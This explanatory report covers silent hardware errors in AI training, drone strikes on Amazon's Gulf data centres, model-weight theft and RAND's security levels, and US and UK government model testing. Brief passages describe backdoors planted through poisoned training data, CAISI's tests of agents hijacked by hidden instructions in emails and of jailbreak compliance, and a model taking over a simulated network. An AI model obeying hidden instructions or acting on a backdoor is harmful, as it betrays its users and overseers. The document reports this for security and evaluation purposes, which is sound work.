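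With 100,000 processors and the same one-minute save, the best interval between saves falls to about 8 minutes and the loss rises to 26%. Cutting the save to five seconds would reduce the loss to about 7%. Operators have therefore worked on faster saves, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes tests of a system that saves after every training step. Google has also shortened the recovery. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that when a group of chips failed during the model's training, the rest continued without it after tens of seconds, whereas the older system had waited ten minutes or more for replacements.

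Young's formula assumes that a failure is visible as soon as it happens. Suppose instead that a chip starts to miscalculate at noon on Monday and engineers first notice something odd at noon on Thursday. With a save every 19 minutes, more than 200 checkpoints would include the errors, and restarting from the latest one would restore them too. The engineers could go back to a checkpoint from before the errors only if they knew when the errors began. They would then lose three days of work, and the faulty chip would still be in the cluster.

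*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case like this at ByteDance. Engineers started ten runs from one checkpoint and watched the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. It spiked in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and spiked again in the fifth and sixth, at different points than in the first two. A software bug would usually cause a spike at the same point each time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware. More often, engineers suspect the software first and lose days or weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

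### Training on faulty machines

Researchers have mostly studied the harm from such errors by simulating them, often by flipping a single bit, but real faults may produce different errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a detailed simulation of faults inside a GPU's circuits, found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied real defects using 15 servers that had failed a cloud platform's production tests. They paired each with a healthy server and ran the same training on both. Healthy servers gave bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the fault.

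The researchers ran three experiments, each of which let errors build up for longer than the one before. In the first, they corrected the faulty server after every block of calculations. Three of the 15 servers made no errors in this test, while the worst got 2.9% of the values wrong in one type of calculation. Some wrong values differed from the correct ones by more than 100 times the size of the correct value. In the second experiment, they reset only the model's weights after each step, and measured the error in the gradient as ‖*g*′ − *g*‖ / ‖*g*‖, where *g*′ is the faulty gradient and *g* is the correct one. The highest ratio on any server at any step was 5.1%.

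In the third, they let the errors accumulate. The faulty servers had almost the same loss as the healthy ones, but the weights steadily drifted apart. One server made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights drifted quickly too. The drift was about as fast on servers with few errors as on those with many, which suggests that even a small error can change the course of training.

A model whose training takes a different path can still perform about as well. The researchers also gave an existing model, Mistral-7B, further training on multiple-choice questions. On one reading test, the model trained on a healthy server scored 90.8%, and the models from most of the faulty servers scored within a percentage point of that. Their answers differed from the healthy server's no more than they would have if the training data had been reordered. But the model from one faulty server scored zero.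 Its loss had spiked near the end of training, with too few steps left to recover.

These experiments could overstate the danger because each model trained entirely on one faulty server, whereas a large run averages that server's gradient with those of many healthy ones. They could also understate it, because the constant checking slowed the machines down and seems to have suppressed some errors. A run of several weeks also offers many more chances for a spike. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) simulated faults in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that repeating the latest step was effective if the bad update was flagged in time.

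### Screening

The simplest way to find a bad chip is to test it when it isn't busy. According to Meta's *Silent errors* (2022), manufacturers test a processor for a few hours, and the firms that assemble servers test it for a couple of days at most. Meta retests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance. It also covers the fleet within days by running very short tests alongside normal work.

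Tests cannot cover every input and operating condition. Two 32-bit numbers can form 2⁶⁴ pairs, and trying them all at a trillion multiplications a second would take seven months, for one operation at one temperature and voltage. Chips can also develop faults as they age. Of the faults that Zheng and colleagues tracked, only a quarter appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared about a year afterwards. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. In Lei and colleagues' trial, the vendor's own diagnostic tests took hours and caught two of eight faulty machines. But all eight were hard cases that had passed earlier screening, and an earlier ByteDance estimate had put the detection rate at about 70%.

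### Repeating the calculation

A second machine that repeats the work can catch errors that tests miss, because it uses the real data. Repeating everything would double the cost, and a third machine would be needed to tell which of the first two is wrong. Ma and colleagues suggest adding one spare group of processors that repeats the work of a different group at each step. In a run with 128 groups, this would add less than 1% to the hardware. The spare group would catch a server that erred at every step within 128 steps, but it would take 128,000 steps on average to catch one that erred in one step out of 1,000.

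Google and ByteDance repeat work when something looks wrong. Google immediately reruns any step with suspicious measurements and compares the results from each device. ByteDance's system, SDCHunter, splits the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data and compares short digital fingerprints of the results at points where processors exchange them. These checks slow the work by less than 4%, whereas taking a fingerprint after every operation would make it take almost eight times as long. SDCHunter has found 40 defective GPUs, and training can usually resume within an hour. However, it starts only after an alarm, so it misses corruption that never triggers one.

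Comparing machines' results works only if healthy machines produce identical results, and by default they often don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. ByteDance fixed the order of every operation, which changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) lists exact repeatability as a strict requirement.

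Even exact comparison can miss errors. *SiliFuzz* (2021) distinguishes an electrical defect, which affects one or a few chips, from a logic bug, which every chip of that design shares. Two chips with the same logic bug will give the same wrong answer, which is a common-cause failure. Comparison will likewise miss tampered training data, because healthy machines will all learn from it.

### Checksums

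A checksum tests a calculation without repeating all of it. Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, in which two tables of numbers *A* and *B* produce a third, *C*. The sum of each row of *C* should equal what *A* gives when it multiplies the row sums of *B*, or in symbols

*C***1** = *A*(*B***1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. For example, if *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The row sums of *B* are 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by them also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty chip had put 26 in place of 22, the first row would add up to 45 and reveal the error. For tables with *n* rows and columns, the multiplication takes about *n*³ steps and the check only about *n*², a tiny fraction when *n* is in the thousands.

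Rounding complicates this check because much AI training uses a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The two sums therefore seldom match exactly, even on a healthy chip. Engineers have to allow some tolerance, and real errors within it can go undetected. Ma and colleagues found checksums unreliable for detecting errors. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) identifies closed vendor software as another obstacle, since it contains the main multiplication routines and operators cannot modify it.

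ByteDance's Aegis, which Lei and colleagues built, calculates its sums from the more precise numbers that a GPU holds internally before rounding. When the check used the rounded numbers, an error had to be about 10,000 times larger to be caught as reliably. Training already calculates some results twice to save memory, and Aegis found 12 of the 18 incidents by comparing them. It rechecks suspicious results when a GPU would otherwise be idle.

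Aegis slowed training by only 0.86%, partly because it applied checksums to just a sample of operations. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, the slowdown cost about $600,000 over the deployment, or $33,000 per incident, which seems cheap compared with a ruined training run. Other checks later found one more faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the model that Aegis did not cover.

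### Who works on the problem

Operators see the wrong answers, while manufacturers know the circuits, so neither can easily solve the problem alone. Both take part in the Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares designs for data-centre hardware. *Computing's Hidden Menace* (Parthasarathy, 2024) describes its working group on silent data corruption. According to Meta, Google, Microsoft, Arm, AMD, NVIDIA and Intel were among the companies that worked together on test designs and measurements in 2023, and a joint call for academic research selected six winners. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability* reports that the project has also published a white paper on the problem in AI, with authors from NVIDIA, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Membership is voluntary, so the project cannot make a manufacturer publish its defect rates. The rates from Meta, Google and ByteDance all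 come from large-scale operators.

The US national laboratories studied the problem earlier, in supercomputing. Dixit and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which researchers, including some from the Sandia and Oak Ridge laboratories, deliberately corrupted one in five million messages between processors on a 96-node cluster and tested ways to correct them.

Since the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, the Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore laboratories have relied largely on computer simulations, backed by old test data and non-nuclear experiments, to judge whether the country's ageing nuclear weapons would still work. Each small step of a simulated explosion starts from the result of the last, so a wrong value carries forward much as it does in AI training. But later training data can correct an AI model's weights, and developers can test the finished model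 as often as they like, whereas the laboratories cannot set off a weapon to check a simulation. They can check the simulation's total energy, which reveals an error if it changes when it should not. This check would miss an error that puts the right amount of energy in the wrong place.

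## Protecting data centres and model weights from attack and theft

Unlike chip failures, which are more or less random, attacks have a chosen target and time. On 1 March 2026, drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, as calling it the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider. The United States and Israel had bombed Iran the day before, and Iran was retaliating against Gulf states that host American bases.

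### What the drones hit

Amazon's UAE region has three availability zones. At about 4:30 pm local time, "objects" struck a data centre in one of them, mec1-az2, and started a fire, according to the Amazon notice in 404 Media's *amazon data centers on fire after iranian missile strikes on dubai*. The fire service cut the power, including the generators. A second zone, mec1-az3, also went down. In Bahrain, a drone struck close to a data centre and one zone lost power. Water from the firefighting added to the damage at some sites.

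Virtual servers, file storage and databases failed across the region. Three large UAE banks reported disruptions, as did two payment firms and Careem, an app for rides and deliveries. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* reports that Amazon worked first on its main storage service and on DynamoDB, because many other services depend on them. Amazon also held back the launch of new servers while the databases recovered, as it had in Virginia five months earlier.

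Engineers had ended the Virginia outage in under fifteen hours, but the burnt buildings needed physical repair. Amazon at first said recovery would take at least a day. By 30 April it expected several months, and its status page still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). A second Bahrain zone had failed in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in mec1-az2, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). By then most customers had moved elsewhere. In late October Amazon had still not restored Bahrain or parts of the UAE, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

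### Why one spare zone was not enough

Amazon designs a region to survive the loss of one zone. Suppose a region has three zones, each normally running at 60% of its capacity. If one fails, the other two can share its work and run at 90%. If two fail, the third can't handle the whole load, which is 180% of its capacity.

Databases can also stop accepting changes while some of their machines still work. DynamoDB keeps copies of each item in three zones and accepts a change only when two copies have recorded it, so that no single loss can erase an accepted change. If only one zone is left, no second copy can record the change, and DynamoDB has to refuse it.

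Dividing a cloud region into separate zones makes sense if the zones fail independently, but a war can disable several at once. Amazon places the zones of a region within about 100 kilometres of each other so that data can travel between them quickly. That separation is enough to protect against most fires and floods, but a single drone raid could easily reach more than one zone.

Customers with backups in another region could restart there. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that some banks, hospitals and government agencies could not, because data-residency laws required them to keep their data inside the country. Such laws protect privacy and national control, but they also expose every copy to the same war. Christian expects that governments may have to allow foreign backups. Estonia found a compromise in 2017, when it agreed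 with Luxembourg to keep copies of essential state records in Luxembourg on servers under Estonian control.

### What is known about the motive

Amazon has described the damage but said little about the attack. It first reported a localised power problem. By 3 March it had confirmed that drones "directly struck" two UAE sites, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), but it did not say who sent them.

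*Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports a statement by Iran's Fars News Agency that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to identify the part such centres play in the enemy's military and intelligence work. The Revolutionary Guard, Iran's elite military force, said it chose the site because Amazon runs software there for the US military. Amazon declined to comment on either claim. Both claims concern Bahrain, where the drone landed nearby, and neither explains the two direct hits in the UAE.

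There is little evidence that the strikes hurt the US military. The military uses Amazon's cloud, and several news organisations reported that it used the AI model Claude, which runs on that cloud, during its attacks on Iran. But nobody has shown that this work ran in the Gulf. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said that sensitive government work stays in US-only facilities, though the strikes may have affected some contractors' data.

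Iran's later conduct makes a deliberate campaign more plausible. In late March the Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18 companies that it might attack. On 21 July it claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site with cruise missiles. Altawell could not verify the claim (*Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026), and Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline since April. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened anyone who gave land, energy or money to AI companies that he considered complicit in attacks on Iran, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

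Fences, guards and cameras protect a data centre against intruders on the ground, but they don't protect the cooling units and generators that stand in the open. An attacker who destroys enough of these can shut the centre down even if the servers are undamaged. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, has suggested missile defences for centres in the Gulf. The UAE is considering putting data centres underground and may also spread its planned five-gigawatt AI campus over several sites. Construction worth more than $100 billion has mostly continued across the Gulf, although insurance now costs much more.

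### Why nobody can take back a stolen model

Spreading a model over many sites makes it harder to destroy but gives thieves more buildings and connections to attack. A thief who copies the model's weights leaves the original in place, so the service keeps running and the owner may never notice the theft.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why the weights are the best thing to steal. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million in computing alone. Someone who has the weights needs only the model's basic design, which they can often infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

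A developer can normally block an abusive customer, correct a fault or withdraw a model, but only when the model runs on its own machines. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without supervision, remove its safeguards with further training and pass it on. If the weights reach the open internet, nobody can recall them. Newer models will surpass a stolen one, but it will keep whatever dangerous abilities it has.

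RAND counted one leak of a leading model, and arguably two. In 2023, approved researchers who had received Meta's LLaMA model, or people who had access through them, put it online. In early 2024, an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked another model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, which is compatible with RAND's count if a leak by someone with permission to access the model is not theft. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weakly reassuring, because many of RAND's national-security experts said that the great majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

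Sabotage can also be hard to notice. An attacker might alter the weights, or plant misleading examples in the training data, so that the model behaves normally until it receives a secret signal. A digital fingerprint of the finished weights reveals any later change, but not hidden behaviour the model learned in training. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes reliable detection of such poisoned data as an unsolved research problem.

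### Five levels of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessed passwords and bribery to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Some need little skill or money. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. The experts helped score how feasible each method was for each of five classes of attacker, and RAND defined a security level (SL) for each class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

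| Level | Attacker the system should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everyone at random | Multifactor login, limited access rights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal staff | Several people must approve sensitive access |
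| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection |

Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft standard is the source of the SL5 measure in the table, describe the SL5 attacker as a state operation equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of published research, lasting several years and costing up to $1 billion. At SL4, the same states use their ordinary methods, and the most capable can mount more than 100 such operations a year. Repeated attempts greatly increase the risk. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and 20 of them targeted one company, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third.

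Limits on outgoing data are one example of how the higher levels work. A thief could copy two terabytes of model weights in 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. If the hardware lets out only one megabit a second, the theft would take about six months, even for a thief who controls all the software. That limit still allows roughly 20,000 words of text a second, which would be plenty for a research team but far too little for a public chatbot with millions of users. SL5 is therefore easiest to imagine for models that a company uses internally, such as those that carry out AI research.

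The experts disagreed much more about the most capable attackers than about the others, so the boundary between SL4 and SL5 is partly guesswork. The levels also do not cover ideas, such as training methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a rival can learn some of these from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Better protection of the weights might lead spies to focus on researchers.

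### How far the companies have got

Companies do not publish their security level. A speaker at the research organisation FAR.AI estimated in an undated talk, *Security*, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or reaching SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. This is one person's judgement, but it is consistent with companies' public commitments.

Anthropic's standard for its more dangerous models, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is meant to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees and states that use broad, untargeted methods. This level of protection is close to SL3. The evaluation scored Anthropic 10% on setting measurable security thresholds because the company had offered only a vague estimate of the resources involved. Anthropic expected to need protection against state-level theft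 later.

Other commitments were weaker. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely.

None of this shows how well the companies protect their models in practice, and a firm may do more than it promises. But no known facility meets SL5. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind the draft standard, wants companies to have the ability by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft.

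### A national programme for Level 5

In an essay published by IFP, members of the RAND team propose that the US government lead the work over two to three years, with the White House coordinating the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. They divide the work into five areas.

For hardware, the government would share secret anti-tampering technology with chipmakers and trace where components come from. This would have to start early because current AI chips are not designed to resist an attacker who can physically open them. For software, the National Security Agency would work with CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, to give AI companies better ways to find weaknesses in their code. DARPA, the US military's research agency, would develop tools that replace insecure code or prove code correct. Personnel security would mean deeper background checks, tighter control over who can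 reach the model weights, and protection for staff who receive threats. Work on facilities would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run finished models. For integrated security operations, government hackers would test AI companies' systems by attacking them every quarter, and intelligence agencies would warn companies about foreign plots.

IFP says full-scale facilities would cost "tens of billions" of dollars but gives no total for the whole programme. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Amazon has committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026. If the facilities cost $30 billion, that would be about 14% of Amazon's commitment.

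As with outages, the argument for public money is that a company bears only part of the loss if someone steals or sabotages its model. IFP adds that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. Companies will therefore spend too little, but it does not follow that taxpayers should make up the difference. The industry can evidently afford to build the data centres, and a law requiring every leading developer to reach a given level of security would remove the competitive disadvantage without a subsidy.

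Government help is harder to replace because companies can't vet staff with the powers of a state, or read intelligence about foreign hackers unless an agency shares it. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough for SL5. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also predicts that companies will need advice from intelligence agencies at the highest security levels.

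A serious objection to the draft standard is that it would slow research. Engineers would have to test and sign every program before it could run next to the weights. The weights would have to stay in one building, and larger transfers between sites would have to be made on encrypted disks. That could rule out training one model across several data centres. It would also concentrate a company's most valuable asset in a single place, where a missile strike could destroy it. Encrypted backups elsewhere would reduce that risk, but each would need the same protection from theft.

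IFP replies that the country should develop the tools now, which need not slow anyone down, and decide later whether to use them. This is a reasonable answer for research and pilot sites, but it only postpones the objection to full use. A company that switched to SL5 in an emergency would face all of the delays just when it was competing hardest.

The proposal would also concentrate control. The government would own the facilities, private partners would help to run them, and only vetted people could enter. Smaller developers might not get a place, and independent researchers would find it harder to study the models inside. RAND notes that companies find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services target domestic organisations. A facility that keeps out every foreign state gives its own government considerable power over the models, so rules on who may use them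 and who inspects the operator would matter as much as physical security.

### Critical infrastructure in law

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's economy, security or public health. Many data centres fit that definition, but their legal treatment differs between the United States, Britain and the EU.

US policy set out 16 critical-infrastructure sectors in 2013 and kept them in 2024. None is specifically for data centres, though many data centres belong to the information-technology or communications sector. Membership gives operators access to government advice and threat warnings, but most cooperation is voluntary, and membership does not by itself oblige a data centre to meet a security standard.

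Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation brought government support in emergencies and closer contact with the security agencies, but no new legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would require data centres of one megawatt or more to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The threshold would be ten megawatts for data centres that serve only their owner.

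The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 already imposes such duties on cloud and data-centre providers, which it lists among its sectors of high criticality. They must protect their systems and the buildings that house them, and send a first warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident. Member states must set the maximum fine for the most important providers at €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or above that level.

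These duties should make ordinary break-ins and outages less common, but they fall well short of SL5. RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure, and concludes that existing requirements do not reliably keep states out.

Data-centre rules also apply to the operator of the building or cloud, which may not be the company that owns the model. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. Under the accompanying voluntary code of practice, companies should plan for at least insiders and non-state attackers, which roughly corresponds to SL3.

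National designations do not bind a foreign army. The laws of war protect civilian buildings, but a data centre can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. Even then, the attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to that advantage. A centre that runs both banking and military software therefore has weaker legal protection than one that serves only civilians, which is a reason for armed forces to keep their computing in separate buildings.

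## Government testing of AI models in the United States and Britain

The security a model's weights need depends on what a thief could do with the model. Two government bodies, AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, try to find this out through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. CAISI is part of the standards agency NIST.

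### Two safety institutes change their names

Both bodies began in November 2023 as AI Safety Institutes. Ministers gave the British one a remit ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not cover bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but dropping bias and freedom of speech narrowed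 its remit. The new name is also slightly misleading because it suggests that the institute is interested only in deliberate attackers. Kyle made clear in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the staff also study how AI could undermine human control, which could happen without anyone intending it.

The American institute became CAISI in June 2025, under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It kept its testing work, but Lutnick also made it the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government. Officials now use its agreements with developers partly to learn how the country is doing in international AI competition. By November 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

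### What the companies hand over

Five developers have agreements with CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The agreements let government scientists test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

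Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, or none. An ordinary chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, so testing it measures how well it refuses but reveals little about its capabilities. A thief with the weights could train the refusals away, and ordinary users keep finding wordings that get around them. Testing the version with reduced safeguards therefore shows roughly the worst that could happen. Evaluators need a separate test of the finished product to learn whether its safeguards hold. Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents broke into real companies during tests.

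A standards agency lacks the expertise to judge some results, such as whether a model has correctly described a step in building a nuclear device, which only someone with access to weapons secrets can confirm. In November 2024 the American institute therefore set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's first members as the defence, energy and homeland-security departments and the National Institutes of Health, with ten Energy Department laboratories taking part. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies. They develop tests and attack models together, and the newer agreements let them do so in classified settings. This makes the nuclear and biological tests more competent, but it also means outsiders may never see the results.

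### Money, powers and publications

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding at about $15 million by including half of a two-year loan. Transformer says Britain's AISI has almost six times that amount, and Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* says AISI has about eight times the $10 million figure. These comparisons imply that AISI's budget is $80 million to $90 million a year. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

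Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI needed more money to recruit testers who could earn far more in industry. A bill that a House committee approved unanimously in June would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million.

More money would not by itself give CAISI any authority. Neither institute can compel a company to submit a model, delay its release or fix a fault. Relying on companies' cooperation is more awkward for AISI because the leading developers are American. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request. *OpenAI and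 Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by then AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The following Monday, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology cannot count on any arrangement being permanent, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should not depend entirely on seeing models early. They suggest that it also help set requirements for private testing firms, which Britain's accreditation service could then certify.

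The two bodies differ most in what they tell the public. In June 2026 officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says internal testing continued. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the government had already removed the announcement of the three May agreements from its website within a week of posting it. Congress began asking about the missing assessments in August, and CAISI had not resumed publication by early November.

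AISI continues to publish, and developers credit it by name. Transformer noted that the documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses that AISI had found and none from CAISI. That may understate CAISI's contribution, since a company probably could not publish a classified finding. Still, outsiders have much more evidence for judging the British testers than the American ones.

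CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. As of 8 November, the head of NIST was still filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees or the industry will soften the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it money and the influence it lacks. Transformer found that CAISI's tests had little effect on the government's decision in June to restrict two Anthropic models.

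AISI's position was stronger at the start of December. Its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the end of November that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. They said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham based his call for a G20 agreement in 2027 on the letter. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* says that the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but does not say how much of that is for AISI. The institute still has no power to demand a model.

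### Two evaluations

In April 2026 AISI published a test of Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. Earlier tests had mostly given models separate hacking puzzles. To find out whether this model could link many steps into a complete attack, AISI built a simulated company network. Taking it over required 32 steps, from looking around to gaining full control, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. The model took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

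Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can do it, but they give only a rough idea of how often. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The difference may hardly matter to an attacker, since even at 7%, ten tries would give a better than even chance of at least one success. AISI's own caveats matter more. The network had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The result is therefore good evidence of a danger only to small, poorly guarded networks. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that other countries wanted to learn from AISI after the test.

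CAISI's best-known public evaluation, from September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on ability, cost and security. CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American models through 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. One test covered hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads while it works, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the hidden instructions. In another test, when the evaluators used a common trick for getting round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

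The hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and ran malicious programs only in a simulation, so CAISI measured how readily they obeyed, not how much damage they would do at a real company. The results will also date quickly, because developers replace models every few months. Still, chance is unlikely to explain such wide gaps between models, and a firm choosing a model for its agents could use the results directly. The method was more neutral than Lutnick's announcement, which presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates. Claims like that make people doubt a tester's independence even when its measurements are sound.

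In newer work, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If that pattern holds, defenders have about half a year after AISI finds a dangerous skill in a closed model before anyone can download a model with the same skill.

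### Rare failures

AISI tested whether Mythos Preview had a particular ability, and a single success is enough to show that a model has an ability. But a hospital or an air force that wants to rely on a model needs to know that the model will almost never do something disastrous, and no number of good results can completely prove that.

Statistics can at least put a limit on the failure rate. Let *p* be the chance that a model fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

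(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The table assumes that each trial takes an hour and that 1,000 can run at once.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
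| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342 years |

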